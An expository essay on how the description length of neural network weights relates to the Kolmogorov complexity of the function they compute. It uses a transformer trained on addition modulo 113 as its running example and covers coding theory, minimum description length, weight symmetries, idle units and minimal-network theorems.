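# Compressible neural network weights and simple functions

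## Describing a network's weights and describing the function it computes

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights (θ). Its architecture is the fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps that use those weights. Together, the weights and architecture determine an output for every input, and this mapping is the computed function, f_θ. Training changes the weights but not the architecture.

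A network's weights and the function it computes are different objects, and they can differ enormously in description length, the number of bits a message needs for its receiver to rebuild the object exactly. The difference matters because of Occam's razor, the idea that among explanations that fit the data equally well, the simplest is the one to trust on new data. Networks with billions of weights often predict well outside their training data, even though they hardly look like simple explanations. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, point to compression work that may explain this, in which the true complexity of a trained network is far lower than its parameter count suggests. How much lower depends on whether one describes the weights or the function, and in what language.

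### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to add two whole numbers, a and b, modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives three symbols, "a", "b" and "=", and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The answer with the highest score is its output. The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, and it represents each symbol with 128 numbers.

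There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. The network fitted the training questions early on and began to get the test questions right as well after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Its final average test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss on one question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A single wrong answer would therefore add at least 0.69 to the total loss, but the total over almost 9,000 test questions is about 0.002. So the network gets all of them right, and on these inputs the function it computes is exactly the addition table.

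Consider three ways of sending that table to someone. Written out in full it has 12,769 entries, each one of 113 values, and one choice among 113 takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, which makes about 87,000 bits. One could instead send the weights. The layer sizes imply about 227,000 of them, and at 32 bits each they take some 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times the length of the table they reproduce. Or one could send a line of Python, `def f(a,b): return (a+b)%113`, which has 28 characters and so takes 224 bits at eight bits a character. If the modulus were 1,000,003 instead of 113, the table would grow to about 20 trillion bits and the program by four characters. (Nanda and colleagues also worked out what the weights do, which involves trigonometric identities and looks nothing like the Python.)

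A network's function can be defined by its answers or by the scores behind them. The Python line reproduces the adding network's answers but none of its scores, of which there are 113 for each question and about 1.4 million in all. Shaw and colleagues define a network's function by its scores, which they take to be rational numbers so that a program can output them exactly. Under that definition, the adding network computes a much more complicated function.

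### Codes and entropy

A computer stores each weight with finite precision. Quantizing a weight rounds it further, to one of a small set of values, such as the nearest multiple of 0.01, which loses information. A lossless code assigns each possible message a string of bits, called a codeword, from which the receiver can recover the message exactly. People who report a lossless code length for a network, L(θ), have usually quantized the weights first, so the code recovers the rounded weights, not the original ones. They have to check separately whether the rounding changed the function.

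In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so codewords can follow one another without separators. If every weight is 0, +1 or −1, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code for these values. A set of codeword lengths ℓ is possible exactly when the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all codewords is at most 1, a condition known as the Kraft inequality. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so no fourth codeword can be added. The inequality lets one treat lengths as probabilities. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) state in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, any probability distribution p over messages yields a prefix code that uses −log₂ p(x) bits for message x, and any prefix code defines such a distribution, so choosing a code implies an assumption about which messages are likely.

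The entropy of a source is the average of −log₂ p(x) over its messages x, and no prefix code has an average length below it. If 0 occurs with probability 0.8 and the other two values with probability 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.92 bits per weight. The code above averages 1.2 bits per weight because it must use at least one whole bit for each zero.

Arithmetic coding avoids this by giving one codeword to the entire message. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and shrinks it once for each weight, keeping the first 80 per cent of the current interval for the value 0, the next 10 per cent for +1 and the last 10 per cent for −1. For the six weights 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, 0, the first two zeros leave 0 to 0.64, the +1 leaves 0.512 to 0.576, and the last three zeros leave 0.512 to about 0.545. Every binary fraction that begins 0.100001 lies in this final interval, so the six bits 100001 identify the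 message, whereas separate codewords need seven bits. Longer messages save more, because the overhead of arithmetic coding is at most about two bits for a message of any length. For 227,000 such weights, arithmetic coding needs about 209,000 bits, while the codewords 0, 10 and 11 need about 272,000.

Entropy is a property of a source, not of any particular message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate the messages are. This holds for a source that sends one of two fixed networks. In the 1960s, Andrei Kolmogorov wrote that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear what they have to do with the information in one novel. A trained network is more like the novel, because it is a single object rather than one of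 a stream of messages.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, in some fixed programming language. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed the idea in the 1960s. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, give the standard illustration. The first billion digits of π have a small K because a short program generates them, while the shortest program for a patternless string just contains the string. Most strings are patternless. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^n strings of length n can be printed by a program that short.

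*Information vs Dimension* (2024) restates a theorem of Cover, Gács and Gray that is more exact than the counting argument. For a source with a computable distribution and finite entropy, the average K of its messages equals the entropy, up to a constant that depends on the distribution. Freshly initialized weights, if treated as truly random draws, are therefore about as incompressible as their distribution allows.

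The definition carries over to functions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) when it receives x. The conditional complexity K(f | s) is the length of the shortest such program when the receiver already has side information s. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) lists the simple upper bound that side information lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of an instruction to ignore it. If the receiver already has both the architecture and the weights of the adding network, the conditional complexity of its function is a few bits, because the program only has to run the network. A receiver who knows only the architecture still needs either the weights or some other description of the function. Published code lengths for weights are almost always conditional on the architecture.

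All of these quantities depend on the choice of programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Let U and V be general-purpose languages. If an interpreter for V written in U takes c bits, any program in V becomes a program in U that is c bits longer, so K in U exceeds K in V by at most c for any string. The same holds in the other direction, with another constant. For objects whose complexity is many millions of bits, the choice among ordinary languages makes little difference.

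The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for short programs, because an interpreter takes far more than 224 bits. In a language with a built-in instruction for addition modulo 113, the program would be just that instruction. The theorem also allows a language in which a one-bit program outputs one particular seven-million-bit weight file. Fixing an ordinary language before looking at the network avoids this problem. The gap between 224 bits and 7.3 million would remain under any such choice, but a gap between 224 and 300 could be due to the choice of language alone.

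An upper bound on K(x) is easy to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. We can improve the bound by running all shorter programs in parallel, one step at a time, and lowering it whenever one of them prints x and halts. The bound eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can decide whether a running program will ever stop.

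No general procedure can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose a routine could. Then one could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would consist of the routine, a loop and the number one million, perhaps 10,000 bits altogether. But by construction, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction. If the routine is longer than a million bits, a sufficiently large number in place of a million restores the contradiction. One might still find the complexity of some particular small object by other means. In practice, though, studies of networks nearly always report an upper bound on a function's complexity.

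A poor result from a compressor is not evidence of a high K either. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the rule gives a probability of one half or less. A code based on the rule uses at least one bit for every bit of this sequence, so it achieves no compression. Yet a program can generate the sequence from the rule's own code, a few extra lines and the desired length, so the sequence's complexity barely grows with its length. Every practical compressor that works by prediction therefore fails to compress some simple sequences.

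Time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output within t steps. It is computable in principle, since one can run every candidate program for t steps and see which ones succeed, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, so this is practical only for tiny cases. As t grows, the time-bounded value falls towards K. Shaw and colleagues use a version that limits memory as well. The two values can differ greatly. A short program can find a perfect move in any chess position by playing out every possible continuation, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, and nobody knows whether a comparably short program could find one quickly. Time-bounded complexity is often the more natural measure for neural networks, since a network such as the adding transformer uses the same modest number of operations on every question.

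### Two-part codes and minimum description length

Description length also gives a rule for choosing between models. A two-part code first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help, and the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen formulated in 1978, prefers the model for which the sum is smallest:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

If the model assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the data. Extra complexity in the model pays for itself only if it saves more bits in the data than it costs. (A prequential code does without a separate model description, and sends each label using a model trained on the labels already sent.)

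The adding network illustrates both the principle and its difficulty. If the receiver knows the 3,831 or so training questions but not the answers, sending the answers plainly takes about 26,000 bits. A model that memorizes them in a lookup table takes as many bits to send as it saves, a point that DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) make about memorization in general in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. The Python line takes 224 bits and leaves nothing more to send. The raw weights also leave almost nothing more to send, but they take 7.3 million bits, about 280 times as many as the plain answers. Taken literally, that count makes the network a very poor model of its training data, even though it answers every unseen question correctly.

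The problem is how the weights are encoded. On the same task, with a network of the same dimensions, DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, and found that the compressed size hardly changed during training. They attribute this to noise from the random initialization and training, which makes up most of the file and which lossless compression cannot remove. When they simplified the weights before compressing them, keeping the change in loss within a fixed tolerance, the compressed size was 30 to 40 times smaller.

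*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) was an early attempt to build a better code into training. Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who sees inputs and correct outputs, and a receiver who sees only the inputs. The sender trains a network of an agreed architecture, then transmits its weights and its error on each training case so that the receiver can recover the correct outputs. If both parties code the weights using a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits needed for a weight grows with its square. Minimizing the total message then means minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty on squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp call this version crude because it codes every weight to the same fine precision, although a network takes far fewer bits to describe if some of its weights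 can be imprecise without harming its predictions.

To solve this, they trained a bell curve Q of acceptable values for each weight instead of a single value. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from Q and transmits it with a code based on an agreed prior curve P. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, he can reconstruct the correct outputs, rerun the same learning algorithm to recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits are subtracted from the message length, so the net length for the weight is the divergence of Q from P, a standard measure of how much the two curves differ. With a prior of standard deviation 1, a weight centred on 0.5 that must be right to within about 0.1 takes 2.8 bits by their formula, and one that may vary by about 0.5 takes 0.6 bits. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit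 the method first to Wallace in 1990.

Any such code still favours some weights over others. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives small weights short codes, so a network with large but perfectly orderly weights looks complicated under it. Shaw and colleagues show that a code that avoids this problem exists in the limit of ever larger transformers. In their construction, most of the weights act as an interpreter, a set of learned input vectors holds a program for it, and the code length depends on the length of that program. The code length of a function f then approaches K(f) plus a constant. Such weights can be hard to find by training. On an algorithmic task, standard training from a random start failed to reach a low-complexity solution that the researchers had built by hand.

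Whether short descriptions deserve trust is also disputed. Sterkenburg critically examines the claim that this theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, starting from the standard lesson that every learning method rests on restrictive assumptions. In a two-part code, those assumptions are in the choice of code.

### Four questions about length

"The complexity of the network" can refer to four different quantities, and a writer can switch between them without noticing. In the table, g stands for any program that might replace the network, and ε for a small tolerated probability of disagreement. The last column shows what follows from the set-up of the adding network with plain 32-bit storage.

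| Question | Quantity | Adding network |
|---|---|---|
| How short a code do these stored weights have? | K(θ), with L(θ) as a bound | at most about 7.3 million bits |
| How short a code do any weights have that compute the same function in this architecture? | smallest L(θ′) with f_θ′ = f_θ | no more than the stored weights |
| How short a program computes the function on every input? | K(f_θ) | no more than the weights plus code for the architecture |
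| How short a program matches the function on likely inputs? | smallest K(g) with g(x) ≠ f_θ(x) at most a fraction ε of the time | about 224 bits, with ε = 0 |

Each row relaxes a requirement of the row above, so each length is at most the one above it, up to a constant. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the stored list of weights but none of the outputs, so a code for these particular weights uses bits to record differences that don't affect the function. A program may use any operation the language offers. Python has a remainder operator, whereas a one-layer transformer has to build the same operation from multiplications and a few nonlinear steps, so even the shortest description of its weights may be long.

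The last two rows differ on inputs that nobody intended. The adding network has 114 input symbols, the numbers 0 to 112 and the equals sign, and its architecture accepts any three in a row. Of the roughly 1.48 million possible strings, 12,769 are proper questions. A string such as "= 7 =" has no correct answer and never occurs in training, but the network still produces scores for it. A table of the network's answers to all the strings would take about 10 million bits, more than the weights take. The 224-bit program matches the network on the proper questions, but there is no reason to expect it to match on the remaining 1.47 million strings.

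Rounding similarly blurs the distinction between the table's rows. If a researcher quantizes a network's weights, compresses them and checks that test accuracy has held up, the result is an exact code for a slightly different network. Unless the two networks agree on every input, the code's length bounds the complexity of some function that behaves like the original on the test distribution. The length therefore belongs in the bottom row, even though the researcher compressed a list of weights.

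## Why short weights imply a simple function and long weights imply nothing

If a network's weights have a short code, the function they compute has a short program. The reverse inference fails, because weights that no compressor can shorten may still compute something as simple as addition. The first fact is an inequality, in which A stands for the architecture and c for a constant that is the same for every network:

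K(f_θ) ≤ L(θ) + 2 log₂ L(θ) + K(A) + c

### From coded weights to a program

To prove the inequality, one writes down a single program that computes f_θ and counts its bits. The program has four parts, one after another:

1. an interpreter of c bits, which can read the description of any architecture, undo the weight code and carry out the network's arithmetic;
2. the shortest program that prints the architecture, which takes K(A) bits;
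3. the number L(θ), so that the interpreter knows how many bits of weights to expect;
4. the coded weights themselves, which take L(θ) bits.

Given an input x, the interpreter runs the second part of the string to get the architecture, reads a number from the third, takes that many bits from the fourth, decodes them into θ, and runs the network on x. This outputs f_θ(x) for every x, so the whole string is a program for f_θ, and the shortest program for f_θ is no longer than this string.

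The term 2 log₂ L(θ) comes from the third part. In binary, L(θ) has about log₂ L(θ) digits, but the interpreter can't tell where they end. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give one standard remedy, which is to put a zero in front for each digit after the first. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and becomes 00101. The interpreter counts the zeros before the first 1, then reads that many digits after it. For the 7.3 million bits of the adding network, this takes 45 bits. With a prefix code for the weights, the third part is unnecessary because the architecture fixes the number of weights, so the decoder can stop after the last one.

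The interpreter is larger, perhaps 25,000 bits for a plain Python program of about 3,000 characters, but still small compared with the weights. The bound is useful only if it is lower than other available bounds. For the adding network, a table of answers takes 87,000 bits, while arithmetic coding needs 209,000 bits for three-valued weights with 80 per cent zeros, so the table gives a better bound. To improve on the table, the code must average less than 0.38 bits per weight, which for three-valued weights requires about 94 per cent zeros.

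### What the proof requires

The argument requires weights of finite precision. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, and far more real numbers than that, so almost no real number has a program that prints its digits. A network that multiplies its input by a number without such a program computes a function that no program can compute. Weights on a computer do have finite precision, but an interpreter that reproduces a network's scores exactly must also add numbers in the same order as the network. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit.

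The code must also be lossless. If a researcher codes rounded weights θ′, the bound holds only for f_θ′, and extending it to the original network requires a further argument.

A bound on the complexity of the rounded network's answers can sometimes be extended to the original's with a small addition. Suppose the rounded adding network disagrees with the original on 128 of the proper questions, or 1 per cent. A program can reproduce the original's answers by running the rounded network and then consulting a list of corrections. Identifying the 128 questions takes about 1,030 bits and giving the right answers about 870 more, so the complexity of the original's answers is at most about 1,900 bits above the bound for the rounded network. This works because there are so few questions. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no computer could store a list of corrections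 for 1 per cent of them. For a network that takes such images, a short code for the rounded weights puts almost no limit on the complexity of the original function over all inputs.

### Different weights, same function

Long weights can still compute a simple function, because many weight settings compute the same function, and a code for the weights has to specify which of them is in the file.

In a layer of hidden units, unit i has input weights w_i, a bias b_i and output weights v_i, and the layer adds up the contributions of its units:

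output = Σ_i v_i · max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes (apart from rounding in the last digit), because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 512 distinct units has 512! orders, and log₂(512!) is about 3,875. If a short program generates the weights in their original order, almost every random shuffle of the units raises K(θ) by nearly 3,875 bits without changing the function. This increase is small, at 7.6 bits per unit, compared with the 8,192 bits needed to store a unit with 128 input and 128 output weights at 32 bits per weight. A coder can also avoid it by sorting the units first.

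Rescaling is a second way to change the weights without changing the function. For any positive number α, max(0, αz) equals α · max(0, z), so one can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by α and divide its output weights by α. If α is a power of two, the change is exact in floating-point arithmetic, barring overflow. With 64 powers to choose from, the choice of α can encode 6 bits per unit, or 3,072 bits for 512 units. Rescaling also changes the description length under codes that favour small weights. If a unit's squared input weights sum to 1, and so do its squared output weights, then setting α to 10 lengthens the unit's description by about 71 bits under the Gaussian code with standard deviation 1.

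Idle units have a much larger effect than either of these. If we add 100 hidden units, each with 128 random 32-bit input weights, and set all their output weights to zero, the new units contribute nothing for any input. (The weights should be fixed-point numbers, because a random floating-point pattern is occasionally an infinity, and zero times infinity is not zero.) But they add 100 × 128 × 32 = 409,600 random bits to the file that no lossless code can remove, about 1,800 times the length of the Python line for addition. A thousand such units would add over 4 million bits. Because we can keep adding units without limit, no formula that uses only the length of the weights can give a lower bound on K(f_θ) beyond the trivial one.

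A pruning program would immediately find units with zero output weights, but other idle parts are harder to spot. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes dead neurons, whose incoming weights keep them from firing on any input, so the network behaves like a smaller one without them. Detecting a dead neuron requires knowing which inputs are possible. Two units can also cancel each other if they have identical input weights and bias but output weights v and −v. Both fire, both have sizeable output weights, and removing only one changes the function. Fifty such pairs with random weights hold another 409,600 random bits, not counting the biases, and each bit is stored twice.

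The same post calls a setting of the weights degenerate if moving it in some direction leaves the network's output unchanged, to first order, for every input. The definition covers the hundred disconnected units, which supply 12,800 of these directions, one for each idle input weight. Researchers can estimate the volume these equivalent settings occupy.

For a function with finitely many inputs, the complexity K(θ) of a network's weights is the sum of two parts, given the architecture and up to a logarithmic error. The first is the complexity of the function's input-output table, and the second is the number of bits needed to pick out θ once the table is known. The initialization noise that DeMoss and colleagues found to dominate their weight files belongs almost entirely to the second part. The size of a compressed weight file is an upper bound on the sum, so if the file is small, both parts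 must be small. A large file may be due to noise alone or to a poor compressor.

### Counting functions

The lower bound on the length of weights applies only to classes of functions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) define a parameter driven algorithm as a fixed procedure T that computes any function F in some class when given a suitable parameter string P(F). For example, T can be a neural network architecture and P(F) its weights. T can be any procedure, even an uncomputable one.

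Two different functions need two different strings, because T always gives the same output for the same string and input. The counting argument that showed most strings are patternless therefore applies to functions too. In a class of 2ⁿ functions, almost all need about n bits.

One of their classes consists of lists of pairwise ANDs. Each input is true or false, and each output is true exactly when two particular inputs are both true. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 different outputs, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the class has about 2^18,900 members. An architecture that can compute all of them therefore needs about 18,900 bits of parameters for nearly every member, or about 2,400 8-bit parameters.

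In one member of this class, output 1 is the AND of inputs 1 and 2, output 2 is the AND of inputs 2 and 3, and so on, with the last output being the AND of the last input and input 1. One line of code describes this function. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how many functions can have short strings but not which ones. For any single function, one can even design a T that assigns it a one-bit string. Similarly, there are 2^87,000 possible answer tables for the adding network's questions. Nearly all of them need 87,000 bits in any architecture that can compute them all, but addition is one of the exceptions.

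Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit also allow T to be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs. One string may then serve for several functions, and if the functions in a class differ from one another on only one input, T needs no parameters. The bound still holds for a set of functions in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. If one string served for two functions, they would differ on at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs, so each function in the set needs its own string.

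They draw the consequence that there is a limit to how far one can sparsify or distill a model while preserving its expressibility, meaning the range of functions the architecture can compute as its parameters vary. That is right for a model that has to keep the whole range. Someone who wants to shrink one trained network needs to keep only one function, and the counting argument gives no reason to think that this function is among the incompressible majority. (How small a network can be for one given function is a separate question with its own theorems.)

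### Functions and their implementations

K(f) is a property of the function, and weights are one of many ways to implement it. *Deep learning as program synthesis* instead places simplicity in the program, proposing that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs. In the discussion under the post, a reader objected that in algorithmic information theory a network is already a program, and that all networks of one architecture have the same description length, the number of parameters times their precision. A search among those networks therefore cannot be a search for shorter programs, so it must be a search for simpler functions. This view also fits what people want to explain, which is success on new inputs, because that success depends only on the outputs. A complete lookup table for modular addition and a network that uses trigonometry give the same answers, so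 they do equally well on every test.

The author answered that the weights implement an "effective program", which in turn computes the function, and compared a network to a chip whose grid of logic components an engineer configures. Every configuration has the same number of bits, but some produce a simple circuit and others an elaborate one. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent depends only on the current weights and their immediate surroundings, not on that program. Two weight settings that compute the same function can therefore behave differently under further training.

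For example, a unit with random input weights and zero output weights contributes nothing to the network's output, but it still fires on some inputs. The gradient for its output weights is therefore generally not zero, and the next training step can make the unit contribute. If its input weights and bias are also zero, it never fires, all its gradients are zero, and training never changes it. The two networks compute the same function, so K(f) is the same for both and cannot explain why training changes the unit in only one of them.

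The author went further and claimed that any notion of a function's simplicity has to refer to implementations. The definition does, since K(f) is a minimum over programs. But that minimum has one value for a given function, whichever implementation is running. Although the lookup table for addition is far longer than the Python line, both compute the same function, which has a single complexity. So we can call a function simple without knowing anything about the weights.

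The reader's premise that two networks of the same architecture have equal lengths holds for plain storage at fixed precision, but their lengths can be very different under a code that exploits zeros or repeated structure. The length after such coding is a rough measure of something like the effective program, which nobody has defined exactly. According to the post, an exact definition is hard to find because outputs change smoothly with the weights. Along a path from weights that implement one program to weights that implement another, there is no natural point at which the first program becomes the second.

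By the end, the two agreed that the claim about generalization concerns the learned function, but the author added that a function doesn't generalize by itself. A learner favouring simple functions does well only if its tasks have simple solutions.

### The constant and the choice of language

Another commenter in the same discussion wrote that simplicity is subjective, because a change of background language can make anything complex look simple. Ebtekar and colleagues state the objection more generally. Every probability distribution has a matching code, so any preference is a preference for short descriptions in some language.

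How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, as an example in arithmetic modulo 19 shows. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict its value at 0. The function f₁(x) = x fits and predicts 0. The function f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits but predicts 9. Belonging to a small class is no reason to prefer f₁, because there are 361 linear functions and also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include f₂. In a language with x³ − 4x² built in, f₂ is as short as f₁ is in ordinary notation.

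In the one-way bound, the choice of language is a choice of interpreter, which affects c. If the interpreter had the adding network's weight file built in, L(θ) would be zero, but c would be 7.3 million bits larger. The inequality would still hold, and moving the weights into the interpreter would not tighten the bound as long as c is counted. When L(θ) is reported without c, readers have to check that the decoder is generic.

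The choice between two generic decoders has a limited effect. Suppose one suits weights with many zeros, the other suits weights with repeated structure, and they rank two networks in opposite orders. An interpreter can include both decoders and read one extra bit to select between them. With a hundred decoders, the selection takes seven bits. Each decoder's own code also adds perhaps tens of thousands of bits to c, which is trivial for a network with billions of weights. The reader in the exchange about effective programs suggested that the constant matters more for smaller datasets, which may be one reason the choice of architecture matters in practice.

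Ebtekar and colleagues reply to the objection by giving up on an absolute measure and measuring program length relative to the information one already has, which they call an information vantage point. They give the computer a second input tape q, which might hold a snapshot of a hard disk and the World Wide Web, and let programs read from it. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program needs only the interpreter's address, not a copy of it. Someone with an ordinary computer can therefore use any of the usual languages with almost no increase in program length. A language with x³ − 4x² built in would add more length, because the formula comes from the three observed inputs and nobody had a reason to single it out before seeing them.

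The theorem behind this concerns prediction. Fill the program tape with coin flips, let the computer read q, and call M^q(x) the probability that its output begins with x. Each n-bit program gets a weight of 2^(−n), so short programs dominate. Used to predict a sequence bit by bit, M^q is a version of Solomonoff induction, and its loss on x is −log₂ M^q(x). For any rival predictor with program p,

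loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant

where I(p : x | q) is the number of bits that having p, in addition to q, saves in describing x. A rival can do much better than M^q only if its program already contains information about the data that q lacks. The length of p doesn't matter as such. Ebtekar and colleagues give the case of a program that includes an endless supply of random bits unrelated to the data. Its description is infinitely long, yet I(p : x | q) is small. The random weights of the disconnected units are a finite case of the same thing, since they lengthen the file without helping to predict anything.

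This determines which language to use, but the choice depends on q, so two people with different q can rank the same two functions differently. A constant that depends on the underlying computer remains, though one can choose the computer to make it small. M^q is uncomputable, and the theory ignores running time, so it doesn't give a number of bits for a particular network. To learn anything about generalization, one also has to fix q before the training data come in, because after training, the shortest description of the network relative to a disk that holds its weights is a file name. Compression-based guarantees on test error likewise require a code chosen in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues allow q to contain a pretrained model when the question is what further training adds. Relative to such a q, a fine-tuned network with billions of weights may have a very short description, because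 only the changes need to be described.

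## Theorems about the smallest network that computes a given function

A trained network can contain any number of idle units, so the length of its weights gives no lower bound on the complexity of its function. The smallest network that computes the same function has no idle units. If an architecture can run any program, and storing a program takes weights not much larger than the program itself, then every simple function can be computed by a small network. By the bound in the previous section, every small network is also a short program, so K(f) approximately determines the size of the smallest network that computes f. The theorems that make this precise differ in how they measure size and in whether the network may use its weights more than once.

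### Weight norm in looped transformers

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves such a theorem for looped transformers. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly until one of its units signals a halt, whereas an ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Musat's version also gains one blank position of working memory at each step, so it can run for as long as a computation needs. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, such as 0.1, and no weight exceeds a fixed maximum.

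Musat measures size by the weight norm ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, the sum of |θᵢ|ᵖ over all weights. For p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay pushes down during training. For every function f that some program computes on all input strings,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the minimum runs over all looped transformers that compute f, of any width, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. A non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. A function of complexity K therefore needs at least about K/log₂ K non-zero weights, and the smallest network gets by with about that many.

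To show that no network can do better, Musat turns each network into a program that lists its non-zero weights. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero contributes nothing, so it can be deleted. The matrices of a network with m non-zero weights then have at most about m rows and m columns, so log₂ m bits are enough to specify each weight's column, however wide the original network was. The row counts and the values of the weights add a number of bits proportional to the norm. The program's length is therefore about m log₂ m bits plus that smaller term, and it cannot be less than K(f).

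The other half of the proof shows how to store a given program in a network. With fixed precision, a weight's value holds only a few bits, so Musat puts the program into the positions of the non-zero weights. A 4-by-4 matrix has 560 possible arrangements of three non-zero entries, enough to encode any nine-bit string. In a 100-by-100 matrix, three non-zero entries encode 37 bits. Bigger matrices hold more bits per non-zero weight, but the network also needs more weights to read them.

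The part that reads the matrix W keeps two pointers, r for the current row and c for the current column. Each is a list of b numbers, all zero except for a single 1. At each step it computes

z = Σᵢ max(0, (Wc)ᵢ + δrᵢ − δ)

Multiplying W by c picks out one column, whose entries are all 0 or δ. In every row but the current one, subtracting δ leaves zero or less, which the maximum turns into zero, so z is the entry at the two pointers. The pointers then move to the next entry, and repeating these steps copies the whole matrix into the network's working memory. Weights that are the same for every program then decode the bits and run the program on the input. Musat used language models extensively in constructing the proofs, but lists every weight of the reader, so one can check this half by hand.

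The weights must have fixed precision because otherwise their norm would not measure how much information they hold. If a weight could have any number of digits, a single weight between 0 and 1 could store a program of any length in its binary expansion. This restriction applies only to the weights, and the values the network computes along the way are exact fractions of any length.

### A program of a million bits

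For a program of n = 1,000,000 bits, log₂ n is 19.9, so the leading term n/log₂ n comes to about 50,000 non-zero weights. Musat's explicit construction uses a matrix with b rows and columns and k non-zero entries, where

b = n / (log₂ n)² and k = n / log₂(b²/n)

with both rounded up. That makes b = 2,518 and k about 375,000, more than seven times the leading term. The reason is the denominator of k, which equals log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n. The correction is negligible for astronomically large n, but here it takes 17.3 away from 19.9 and leaves 2.7.

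| Program length in bits | Leading term | Non-zero entries in the construction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 50,000 | 375,000 | 7.5 |
| 10⁹ | 33 million | 97 million | 2.9 |
| 10¹² | 25 billion | 54 billion | 2.1 |

By these formulas, the ratio falls below 1.1 only for programs of more than 10¹¹³ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some of the excess comes from a loose estimate in the proof. About 146,000 non-zero entries in a matrix of the same size are enough to give 2^1,000,000 arrangements. That is still three times the leading term, and the reader needs up to 11b + 10 more weights, or about 28,000.

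The reader can add more to the norm than the stored program does, because its pointers use many weights of size 1, while the stored entries have size δ. With δ = 0.1 and p = 2, the leading term predicts a squared norm of about 500, but the stored matrix contributes about 3,750 and the reader can add some 22,700. This is consistent with the theorem, which only describes the limit. But if two functions have complexities within a factor of two of each other, the more complex one could easily have the smaller minimum norm, and for a function as simple as addition modulo 113, the theorem gives no usable number. Loading a million-bit program also takes about 6.3 million steps, one for each entry of the matrix, before the network begins to work on its input. Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor the norm of a looped network accounts for running time.

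Musat applies the theorem to training with weight decay. Suppose the training objective is the code length of the data plus λ times the norm. If λ is about log₂ C / δᵖ, where C is the length of the shortest two-part code for the data, the factor log₂ C cancels the logarithm in the theorem, and the penalty behaves like K(f). The function that minimizes the objective then compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code, and the ratio of the two lengths tends to 1. C is not known in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. If C is a million bits, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes log₂ C by only 5 per cent. The result applies only to the minimum of the objective, and Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that drawing weights at random does not favour short programs in the same way.

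### Codes that approach program length

Even when a ratio tends to 1, the absolute error can still be large. For example, a 5% error on a million bits is 50,000 bits. Shaw and colleagues obtain a tighter guarantee by choosing the code for the weights instead of taking the norm as given. For any data set, the shortest two-part code in their scheme is at most a constant longer than the best any program could achieve within the same time and memory limits, and the constant does not depend on the data. These limits correspond to the number of layers and the context length, and as they grow, the guarantee approaches the one for K(f).

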